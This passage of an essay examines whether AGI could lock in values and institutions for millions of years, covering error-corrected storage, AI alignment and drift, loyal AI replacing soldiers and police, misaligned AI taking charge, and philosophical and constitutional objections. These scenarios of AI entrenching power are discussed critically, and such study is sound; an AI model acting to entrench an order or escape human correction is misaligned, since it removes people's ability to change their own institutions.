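A society whose officials never die would also be new, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI would make one possible. Their paper *AGI and Lock-in* lists five views of the very long-term future. Humanity might die out within a million years, competition might push life towards whatever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection might lead everyone to the same goal. The fourth view is that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the next thousand years. The paper defends the fifth, that people could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years. Many different forms of society could be stabilised in this way, so a great deal depends on early choices.

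The argument has three steps. With AGI, people could record a set of values in great detail and preserve that record without loss. They could also build AI systems that act faithfully on those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution made of such systems and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

### Recording values

The written law that founders leave behind omits most of what they thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that writing gave the Bible's writers far more influence than earlier people had, but nobody can tell from the text what they would have thought of dilemmas that new technologies create.

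A preserved mind would be a fuller record. If whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain) becomes possible, later generations could question the founders. Otherwise, an AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders before being stored. In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

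A simulated James Madison, for example, would need to have the internet explained to him before he could rule on it, and his ruling might depend on the explanation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies of such a person in different ways and having them debate the question. They expect this to make the answer much less arbitrary, but perhaps still somewhat arbitrary.

### Error correction

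Stored data decays, but a computer can repair a damaged copy by comparing it with others. Suppose each copy of a file has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and rewrites any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the file is lost only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability is roughly 10*p*³, or 1 in 100 million.

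| Copies | Chance of losing the file in a year | Chance that it survives a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 3 in a million | about 5% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | about 99% |
| 7 | about 1 in 29 billion | over 99.99% |

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from a reported failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed daily repairs. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies of every bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99% chance of containing no errors. Finnveden would then keep five of these sets in different places to guard against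 accidents such as a dropped hard drive, for a total of 25 petabytes. An institution that protected only its most important files this way could easily afford it.

The calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out machines. Like the temple's text, the file lasts as a series of copies, so somebody or something has to keep copying it.

It also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose that a faulty software update corrupts every copy at once, on average once every 100,000 years. Five copies would then be about a thousand times less safe than in the table, and fifty would be hardly any safer than five. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. They would store copies all over the Earth and eventually in space, so that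 only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all, but this would not protect against a bug that all the copies share.

### Acting on the values

The next step requires AI systems that pursue the recorded values. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned with a goal if it is good at achieving the goal and fails only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they think the founders of a lasting order would face an easier problem than most developers do, because human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could take as long as it liked to examine them. The founders might also accept AI whose values were only close to their own, since the alternative would be to trust a thousand generations of heirs.

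The authors think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary human politics is to continue.

Even a well-aligned system might not stay aligned, and error correction alone can't prevent this drift. Error correction restores data to an earlier state, but a system has to alter some of its data to learn, and in a mind built like a human one, those changes could affect its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift. They also suggest periodically resetting the systems that do routine work and having other systems test them. Finally, the institution could put a question to many systems with slightly different experience and follow the majority, which would cancel out random drift.

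Wei Dai, commenting on the forum, described a case similar to the faulty software update in which these precautions might fail. A civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, and the new design maximises something else, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from noticing. A vote wouldn't help because every voter would make the same mistake, and a fresh copy of the original system wouldn't help if it had the flaw from the start.

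Finnveden broadly agreed. A sufficiently cautious civilisation could restrict nearly all its AI systems to narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy. "This seems like a bad idea," Finnveden added. Wei Dai also doubted that a civilisation could stop doing philosophy while still developing technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

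*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing the reflection that would reveal their incoherence. It also raises the possibility that all institutions that reflected seriously would end up behaving in much the same way, in which case only those that refused to reflect could lock in whatever values they liked. This is a problem for anyone who wants an order to be perfect as well as permanent, because the surest way to keep its values fixed is to forbid the inquiry that could show whether they were the right ones.

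### Why earlier states fell

The third step is to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove four things that have brought down or transformed states.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also destabilise a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders to fear or envy. The argument requires only that enough of the world could set one up if it wanted to.

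Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, gave a similar list, but thought competition between societies was the cause technology was least likely to remove. Governments of digital people could still attack one another. Competition might end if one power gained a huge lead through AI, if the major powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky considered lock-in one of the weakest parts of his essay series arguing that this could be the most important century in history.

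Ageing and death force every regime to find new leaders, who may want different things. AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. How much this matters is unclear. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that is right, other causes usually remove dictators before old age does, and ending ageing would do little to prolong their rule unless someone also dealt with those causes.

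New technology can change which values prosper. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the point at which every major technology already exists. Even before then, according to this argument, an already dominant institution would be too far ahead for any invention to let a weak rival overtake it.

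They do mention a difficulty that seems to affect good institutions more than bad ones. Suppose an institution wants to stay in power, do what its people want, and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. A tyrant who cared only about power would not face this conflict, so a decent order may be harder to make permanent than a cruel one.

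Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, the regime would no longer depend on people who could change sides. Any remaining rebels would face an opponent with far greater resources, including enough for whatever monitoring it needed. An institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

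They don't claim that the list is complete. Removing four causes of collapse would not rule out a fifth, but it would weaken the argument that no state will last because none ever has.

### Disasters and outer limits

For natural disasters, Finnveden and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries. The institution would therefore have to be more resilient than humanity is now, and Finnveden and colleagues think it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten the whole world by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Germs couldn't infect them. The ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable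 for complex life in one to two billion years, but millions of years should be more than enough time to reach other stars.

They accept three limits that no amount of preparation might overcome.

- Alien civilisations could be stronger than the institution when they meet it. According to the best models the authors know of, first contact is probably billions of years away. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space should cut each cluster of galaxies off from the rest, and an institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never meet a stranger again.
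- Usable resources will eventually run out.
- Some event might disrupt the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip", in which expansion tears everything apart. Standard cosmology predicts nothing of the kind, but people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, and the authors aren't very confident about the next trillion.

They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned, because they know of no convincing objection but can't show that they have excluded every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are most confident about a stagnant civilisation on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion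 years, and that the probability that this is feasible should be put at no less than 20%. Both estimates concern whether such a society could exist, and the chance that one will exist is lower.

### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways present choices could affect the very distant future, including through immortality. He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended.

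In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of this idea from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change too, and it consistently "rots". People change their values even within a single lifetime. Hanson adds that immortality doesn't bring power, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another. He thinks that only an AI that very rapidly outgrew everyone else could take over and impose its values, and he doubts that this will happen.

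Hanson is right that living forever isn't enough to hold an order in place. Stalin at 500 might want very different things from Stalin at 70, and two copies of him might well have plotted against each other. But firms change largely because new people join them, and programmers usually alter software on purpose. An arcade game from 1985 still plays exactly as it did if its original code is run on an emulator. It "rots" only because the machines around it have changed. Stored values have a similar problem, since people would have to apply them in circumstances the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues try to deal with this through resets, tests and fresh copies, so Hanson's examples are a stronger objection to relying on an immortal Stalin than to the institution they propose.

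A ruler might also choose to make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit these precisely, first as digital minds and perhaps later as biological ones. A religious zealot could choose to stay certain of their faith whatever the evidence. Someone else could choose to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey, so that they would never want to undo the choice. Ordinary people might make similar edits under social pressure, to prove that they abhor the same things as their neighbours. If people who had edited themselves in this way held power for a very long time, everyone else would have to live under their fixed views.

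Values could last even if nobody lived forever. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose which values to give them. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's values too. Such choices could freeze a society's morality even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents in 1700 could have chosen their children's moral views, and each later generation had done the same, many people might still approve of slavery.

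Settling space could also make the distribution of power permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress, because sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. He concedes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. His scenario requires defenders to have the advantage once the last important weapon has been invented, and nobody can know yet whether they will.

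### From ten years to a million

A ruler could secure a million years in stages. Suppose that a world government is very likely to hold power for ten years, and uses that time to make itself very likely to hold power for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods add up to about 1.3 million years. If the government had a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. If its risk of losing power instead started at 10% and halved each period, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power, an example of the fast-falling risk described at the start.

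Finnveden and colleagues add that the values needn't be complete at the start either. A group could first make society stable in general and then decide what it wanted over several centuries, so lock-in might not happen at a single moment.

They and Karnofsky also think that a society that stays open long enough will probably settle into some stable state. If the chance of this were 1% in each century, the cumulative chance would be 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000. The same arithmetic implies that any constitution with a constant risk of collapse will almost surely collapse eventually. This arithmetic supports lock-in only if a stable state is much harder to leave than to enter, which the rest of the argument is meant to show.

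MacAskill thinks much of this could be decided soon. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the long-term future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, a fall of a third would be like learning enough by 2100 to put the odds at about 79 to 21 in favor of one or the other. The estimate is a judgment he made without a calculation, and it leaves most of the uncertainty in place. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi repeat that people may well face moments of lock-in within their lifetimes.

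### Feasible at what price

On the forum, Riedel replied to Wei Dai's example of the flawed argument about pleasure that the paper mostly argued that lock-in was technologically feasible, not that it was desirable or likely. Wei Dai then questioned whether it made sense to ask about feasibility without asking what lock-in would sacrifice. If the only workable method wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, Wei Dai argued, that would be more important to know than that the method worked. Wei Dai conceded that this criticism might be unfair, since other people might not find the feasibility as obvious.

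The authors do think some stability would be worth having, for example to protect basic human rights or to prevent worse values from becoming permanent. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: people may have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson considers the remedy dangerous, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations while everyone reflects on their values could also make its own values permanent.

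## Whether a perfect society must keep changing

Even if a government could keep a society exactly as it is for a million years, that goal might be undesirable or incoherent. Philosophers and novelists have argued for both conclusions, and only some of their arguments depend on the claim that nothing lasts.

### Standing still and improving forever

In *The End of All Things* (1794), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant discusses an angel in the Book of Revelation who swears that there will be no more time. Kant takes this to mean that change will end, since it can happen only in time. In a translation quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Kantian Eschatology* (2017), he says that the idea "outrages the imagination". Nature would be as if turned to stone, and each person's last thought and feeling would stay the same forever. He argues that such a life would seem to them no different from annihilation,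 because thinking takes time and people are aware of their own existence only in time.

Endless improvement didn't satisfy Kant either. He argued that a person's present state, however good, is an ill compared with the better one to come, so anyone who expects to improve forever faces "an infinite series of ills". Greater goods may outweigh these ills, but he thought that nobody could be content without expecting to reach the goal some day. Woo (2024) points out in *Examining a Late Development in Kant's Conception of Our Moral Life* that this reverses Kant's position six years earlier, when he based his case for immortality on endless moral progress.

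He was left with a compromise. People should live as though their circumstances kept changing from good to better forever while their basic moral disposition stayed the same. This resembles an order with fixed values, although Kant was writing about souls. (According to *The idea of the end* (2021), some scholars do read the essay as disguised political criticism.)

A society can keep all its arrangements while its members think, grow old and fall in love, so the objection to a standstill doesn't count against a fixed state. Benedictine monks, for example, have followed much the same rule for almost fifteen centuries and have continued to think.

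Kant's objection to endless progress is also doubtful. A good dinner doesn't become an ill just because a better one is possible. And if a society's shortfall from perfection halves each century, the series of ills is infinite, but it adds up to only twice the first century's shortfall. Kant could answer that contentment doesn't depend on the sum, but a pianist can be content to practise for fifty years without expecting to play perfectly. By 1797 Kant himself held that contentment comes from knowing one has done one's duty, which requires no final state. Both of his objections would apply even in a universe that was certain to last forever, so neither depends on impermanence.

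### Change that nobody can keep out

In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), the English novelist H. G. Wells complained that in older utopias one happy generation followed another exactly like it "until the Gods grew weary". He thought nobody should plan such a society after Darwin. A modern utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent, and it had to adapt to change rather than resist it.

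Part of Wells's case is that a state can't keep change out. Writers used to place their ideal societies in remote valleys or on islands, but epidemics and foreign economic power cross any border, and Wells expected that flying machines soon would too. He concluded that a modern utopia needs a whole planet and a single world-state. This helps the defender of a fixed state more than Wells seems to have noticed, because a world-state has no border and most of the dangers he lists come from across one.

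Another part of Wells's case would apply even to a world-state. He imagines a botanist companion who wants utopia to have a scientific language in which every term has one exact meaning forever. Wells replies that this assumes people already have the right concepts for everything. If 18th-century chemists had fixed their vocabulary permanently, they would have had to keep "phlogiston", their name for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. This argument depends only on people still having things to learn. Wells goes on to make the much stronger claim that nothing endures, and hopes that Heraclitus may at last be getting his due.

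The philosopher Isaiah Berlin also sided with Heraclitus, in an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He observed that children who grow up with the freedom and prosperity their grandparents longed for soon forget the old ills. They face new problems that came from solving the old ones, and solving these will create others.

Solving one problem often creates another, as when cars rid city streets of horse dung and filled them with exhaust fumes. But Berlin's generalisation doesn't show that the new problems are as bad as the old ones, and sometimes they clearly aren't. Vaccination ended smallpox without causing anything comparable. Berlin's examples also come from societies that kept trying new things, and a society that stopped doing so would presumably create fewer problems for itself. He considered a society in which everyone shared the same goals and only technical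 problems remained. He didn't call it impossible, but he thought its members would no longer use their moral and artistic imagination, which is a reason not to want it.

### Goods that conflict

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski began one of the Tanner Lectures by describing his ideal home, a tidy little town in a mountain forest, beside a lake, where Madison Avenue meets the Champs-Élysées. He called himself a utopian because the place was self-contradictory, not merely nonexistent.

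Berlin thought that a perfect society was impossible because some values can't be combined. Most Western thinkers, he said, had assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt the last assumption. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and ruthless citizens, and he saw that humble, forgiving Christians could not run it. He said that nobody could have both moralities, but he didn't call either one false.

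Berlin found conflicts between goods everywhere. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and spontaneity conflicts with careful planning. He argued that anyone who promises that these goods will harmonize in a perfect world must be using the words in a different sense. He called the idea of a perfect whole "conceptually incoherent".

This rules out perfection in the sense of having every good in full, but not in Aristotle's other sense of "complete", in which nothing of the same kind could be better. A family with one free evening can't go to both the concert and the football match, but there may still be no better choice than the concert. Likewise, there might be a balance between liberty and equality that no other balance would improve on. If the two goods have no common measure, as Berlin believed, many different balances could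 be unsurpassed, with no way to rank them.

If Berlin's argument that some goods conflict is right, a perfect society couldn't exist even briefly. It doesn't follow that a society should keep changing, since it could choose one balance of goods and keep it. Alternating between balances would let people enjoy conflicting goods in turn, but different cities could also keep different balances. Some goods depend on conditions that few people would want to bring back, even temporarily. Berlin took from the Italian philosopher Vico the thought that the same harsh society that oppressed the weak produced the *Iliad*, and that gentler people can't write such a poem.

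Berlin's warning about what people will do for perfection is more relevant to plans for a lasting order. He argued that someone who is sure of the final answer can justify any sacrifice to make humanity happy forever. The promise of a million good years makes this reasoning more tempting, because the expected benefit grows with every year the order is supposed to last, even though its founders can be wrong about all of them.

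### Life after the last problem

A society might also be worse off for having nothing left to fix. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which technology has reached its limits and machines do everything useful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he distinguishes this from the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, where scarcity and illness persist but people deal with them better. Bostrom asks what people would do all day in a deep utopia, where their effort serves no practical purpose.

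Another review, Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, lists some of the answers he considers. People could make the universe more interesting, honour their ancestors' traditions, or look for enchantment. They could also give one another purposes, as when a friend needs something only you can do. If I ask my sister to sing at my wedding, a machine with a better voice can't replace her.

Even if people need novelty to stay interested in life, their institutions need not change to provide it. The rules of chess have hardly changed in two centuries, yet players still produce new games. An unchanging constitution could leave just as much room for new songs, friendships and quarrels. A need for novelty would therefore count against a society that controls everything its members do, but much less against one that fixes only its laws.

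Bostrom also expects that people will be able to alter human nature at will. They could then remove boredom, so that nobody tired of hearing the same song every morning for a thousand years. People would no longer object to an unchanging society, but only because someone had altered their desires. A sceptic could fairly compare this with MacAskill's example of a dictatorship that designs its citizens to approve of it.

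The writer Calum Chace doubts that a solved world is possible, for roughly Berlin's reason. In the past each solution revealed several new challenges, and Chace expects this to continue. If so, Bostrom's problem, the loss of purpose, never arises. It would arise only in a solved world that lasts, since people in one about to collapse would have plenty to do.

### A model of changing conditions

A simple model shows when a fixed state can stay the best one. In the model, a farming valley has two possible water laws. Open access lets farmers take as much water as they like, and rationing gives each farm a share. The numbers measure how well the valley does in a year.

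| Conditions | Open access | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 10 | 7 |
| Dry year | 2 | 6 |

Suppose half the years are dry, in no particular order. Permanent open access then scores 6 a year on average, permanent rationing scores 6.5, and rationing only in dry years scores 8 before accounting for the changes in the law. Under this last rule, the law changes every second year on average. If each change lowers the score by *s*, the rule averages 8 − *s*/2 a year, so it beats permanent rationing only if *s* is less than 3.

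Let *V*(*a*, *c*) be the value of arrangement *a* under conditions *c*. A fixed state keeps the same *a* whatever happens, so it stays best only if that *a* gives the highest *V* under all the conditions that occur. A fixed rule for change is a function *f* that assigns an arrangement to each set of conditions. If *f*(*c*) gives the highest *V* for every *c*, the rule stays best and never has to change.

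A fixed arrangement can therefore always remain the best one unless conditions change and the best arrangement changes with them. Both happen in the valley. But a ban on torture might be best in every kind of year, wet or dry, and then a society would lose nothing by making it permanent.

A defender of the fixed state can also reply that the valley should build a reservoir. If the reservoir made water as plentiful every year as it is in a wet one, permanent open access would score 10, which beats the flexible rule's 8 as long as the reservoir costs less than 2 a year to run. This is a good reply, because keeping conditions stable is sometimes wiser than adapting to them. Once conditions are stable, any change to a society at its best makes it worse, just as changing any line does in the hexagram Ferrying Complete.

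But the rulers would have to keep everything that affects which law is best from changing, including what people know. Suppose a farmer discovers a cheap way to make fresh water from the sea, and a third law would then score 14. To keep open access the best law, the rulers would have to suppress the discovery. They might succeed, and their valley would then be the best one possible for people who don't know about desalination, but the discovery could still improve it. The defender can still argue for a fixed state that is best for its conditions, but that state falls short of perfection if there is anything left to discover.

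The fixed rule has a similar weakness. A list such as "ration in dry years" covers only the conditions its writers foresaw. A procedure such as "hold a vote" also covers unforeseen conditions, but voting may work well only in some of them. If people could copy themselves as software, a candidate could create a million loyal voters overnight, and whoever owned the most computers would win.

### Reflecting before choosing

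MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity should delay choosing a final society. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill describes a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

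His more recent idea of viatopia is broader, and the long reflection is one form it could take. In his essay for Forethought, published in January 2026, he compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education would help. He adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. A cruel society would also find these useful, so he adds conditions meant to help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

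MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism and with piecemeal reform, which Popper preferred and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". Piecemeal reformers deal with the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill sees much to recommend this but thinks it will fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once. He argues that without some idea of where society should be going, nobody can say whether governments should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for thought. A piecemeal reformer could reply that governments can set priorities without such an idea by putting the avoidance of disaster first. That reply works better when one problem is clearly more urgent than another than when the choice is between faster cures and caution, since people also die when cures are delayed.

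A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more basic doubt about who "we" are, writing that if humanity could discuss its goals productively, it would have done so already, so expecting agreement is itself utopian. Berlin's argument suggests a related worry that if ultimate goods conflict and have no common measure, centuries of good debate might end with several positions that no argument can decide between. MacAskill's provisional list partly allows for this, since a society that keeps many futures possible need not pick one. But the hope that better arguments will win depends on there being better arguments on most important questions.

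### Clauses that last and laws that expire

The Basic Law, adopted as West Germany's constitution in 1949, allows two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament to amend most of its provisions, and they have done so more than sixty times. But Article 79(3), which Germans call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states.

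The drafters had seen a parliament abolish democracy by a legal vote. In 1933, after the arrest of many of its members, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. It did so under a rule that set no limits on what a two-thirds majority could change.

Under the model, a permanent clause protecting human dignity is sensible, because it is hard to think of conditions in which people would be better off without that protection. Permanently protecting the division into states is much riskier, because it is one of many ways to spread power, and some future change in population or technology might make another one better.

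Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he wrote that "no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law", because the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. After that, he argued, their laws would bind a majority who had never agreed to them.

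Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal old laws was enough, since factions and private interests can block a repeal that most people want. If a legislature deadlocked over one in five of the laws it reviewed, those laws would all stay in force without an expiry date, but would all lapse with one, including the good ones. Madison raised this danger in his reply. He feared gaps with no government, quarrels at every renewal, and the loss of respect for old institutions. He added that the dead leave benefits, such as a country's independence, as well as burdens, and that the living can fairly owe something in return.

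Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, revives Jefferson's idea because AI might make it possible to enforce a commitment forever. He suggests that major new laws and global institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years. The limit could also be an amount of computation, because AI systems that thought a hundred times faster than people would do 2,000 years of thinking at human speed in those 20 years. He especially recommends temporary rules on questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

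MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The Enabling Act is a less encouraging example. It also had an expiry date, but when that date came four years later, the Reichstag contained no opposition, and it renewed the act twice. An expiry clause protects people only while someone is free to vote against renewal, just as a permanent clause protects them only while judges and officials obey it. AI enforcement could make either kind more reliable, but it could also enforce a mistaken permanent clause as strictly as a wise one, whereas a mistaken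 expiry date at least gives people a chance to vote again.

### Changing the rule for change

Jefferson's plan for all laws to expire after 19 years has an awkward consequence when applied to itself. If the expiry law also expires, the next generation could replace it with a perpetual constitution. If it doesn't expire, it is a perpetual law of the kind he said no society could make. He would presumably answer that it is a natural right of the living rather than a law anyone made.

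The German clause raises a similar question, because Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Parliament could apparently delete it and then abolish the states. Most German constitutional lawyers say the clause implicitly protects itself. But Article 146 allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the old limits would bind it.

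Every fixed rule for change raises the question of whether people can change the rule itself. If they can, they may one day vote to end voting, and if they can't, they may have to keep the rule in conditions that make it harmful, as with the candidate who copies voters. A second rule could govern changes to the first, but the same question would then apply to the second rule.

This regress is a weaker objection to coherence than it looks, because a society doesn't need infinitely many rules if one rule can be used to amend the others and itself. The society could also make the most fundamental changes the hardest to make. Suppose that at any given time there is a 10% chance that a passing mood would lead voters to abolish elections. If abolition required three votes, each a generation apart, and the moods were independent, the chance of abolition would fall to 1 in 1,000. In a society without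 ageing, though, the same people would vote all three times, so the moods might not be independent.

Making a rule hard to change helps it last longer but doesn't make it permanent. Designers therefore have to choose between trying to make permanent something that might turn out to be wrong and leaving everything open to change, in which case people might lose everything the rule was meant to protect. MacAskill accepts some of the first risk when he asks for structures that nobody can easily overturn, though people could still change such structures if enough of them wanted to for long enough.

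Another reader of Forethought's newsletter went further the other way and proposed a viatopia "all the way down", a society that would never give a final answer to the question of how to live. It would always be on the way to a better society, which would itself be on the way to another. The reader wasn't sure that this was fully coherent. It seems coherent enough, since people can treat every answer as provisional, including the answer that all answers are provisional. But Kant found this kind of endless progress unsatisfying, and a society that refused all irreversible choices might never settle another star, however long it had thought about it, just as someone who keeps every career open never becomes a surgeon. The proposal is most attractive where a society can undo what it tries.

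### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's lock-in paradox applies the same difficulty to the whole world. He argues that leaving everyone alone wouldn't keep the future open, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried hardest to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. A country with more children or faster growth may also spread its values, though neither makes it morally better. So he would protect some institutions now, including free speech, political experiments and perhaps international limits on any one country's population, similar to antitrust law.

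Hanson replies that the central power needed to enforce such limits is dangerous, and he questions whether the reflection would achieve much. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values so far. He guesses that values will converge much faster under a body that regulates competition than under competition itself. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

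MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought partly addresses the concern about central power. He wants to stop any single country, even a democracy, from becoming dominant after AGI, because rulers who no longer need human workers or soldiers could more easily turn autocratic. He would prefer that several countries develop superintelligence together, or that one country do so while dividing power among several companies and protecting itself against a takeover. He admits that any single project runs a strong risk of producing one extremely powerful body, so he wants power within it to be divided. He also suggests that such a project's governance could be temporary, because nobody yet knows the right arrangement.

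If a temporary protector gives up its powers after 20 years, the competition it held back can start again, but if people keep renewing it, it effectively becomes permanent. It could avoid both outcomes if reflection settled the main questions quickly, but MacAskill has suggested that this might take many centuries. Over 500 years, a protector with 20-year terms would come up for renewal 25 times. If it had a 2% chance of seizing permanent power each time, the chance that it never did so would be about 60%.

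## Whether the doctrines say more than the second law of thermodynamics

A world government that survived every vote on its renewal would still need usable energy. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues accept that the supply will eventually run out because of the second law of thermodynamics. The law states that entropy does not decrease in an isolated system, which is one that exchanges no energy or matter with its surroundings. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of the system would look the same from outside (strictly, physicists use the logarithm of that number). If the Buddha, Heraclitus and the *Yijing* commentators only made the same point as the second law, a designer of a world order could learn it from a physics textbook instead.

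### What it costs to keep things in order

The second law is statistical. Things tend towards disorder because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. The hexagrams can illustrate this, although they weren't designed to. Only Ferrying Complete has all six lines in their proper places, but 20 hexagrams have exactly three lines in place. Suppose someone starts from Ferrying Complete and changes one line, chosen at random, every day. The first change spoils the order, and in the long run the hexagram has two, three or four lines in place about 78% of the time. It returns to perfect order once every 64 days on average. With 100 lines instead of six, the average wait would be about 3 × 10²⁷ years. A cup of milky coffee contains more than 10²⁴ molecules, so nobody will ever see the milk separate from the coffee by chance.

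Order can still increase in one place if disorder increases by at least as much somewhere else. A refrigerator needs at least 73 joules of electricity to move 1,000 joules of heat from its interior at 2 °C into a kitchen at 22 °C. The entropy of the food falls and the entropy of the kitchen rises. A living cell keeps its structure in a similar way by breaking down sugar and giving off heat, and a city does so by using food and fuel. None of these is an isolated system, and neither is the Earth, which takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space.

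Keeping records also releases a minimum amount of heat whenever someone erases a bit, as the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. The bit could be 0 or 1 before it is erased, but it is always 0 afterwards. Erasing it therefore halves the number of possible arrangements of the memory, which lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature *T* they absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

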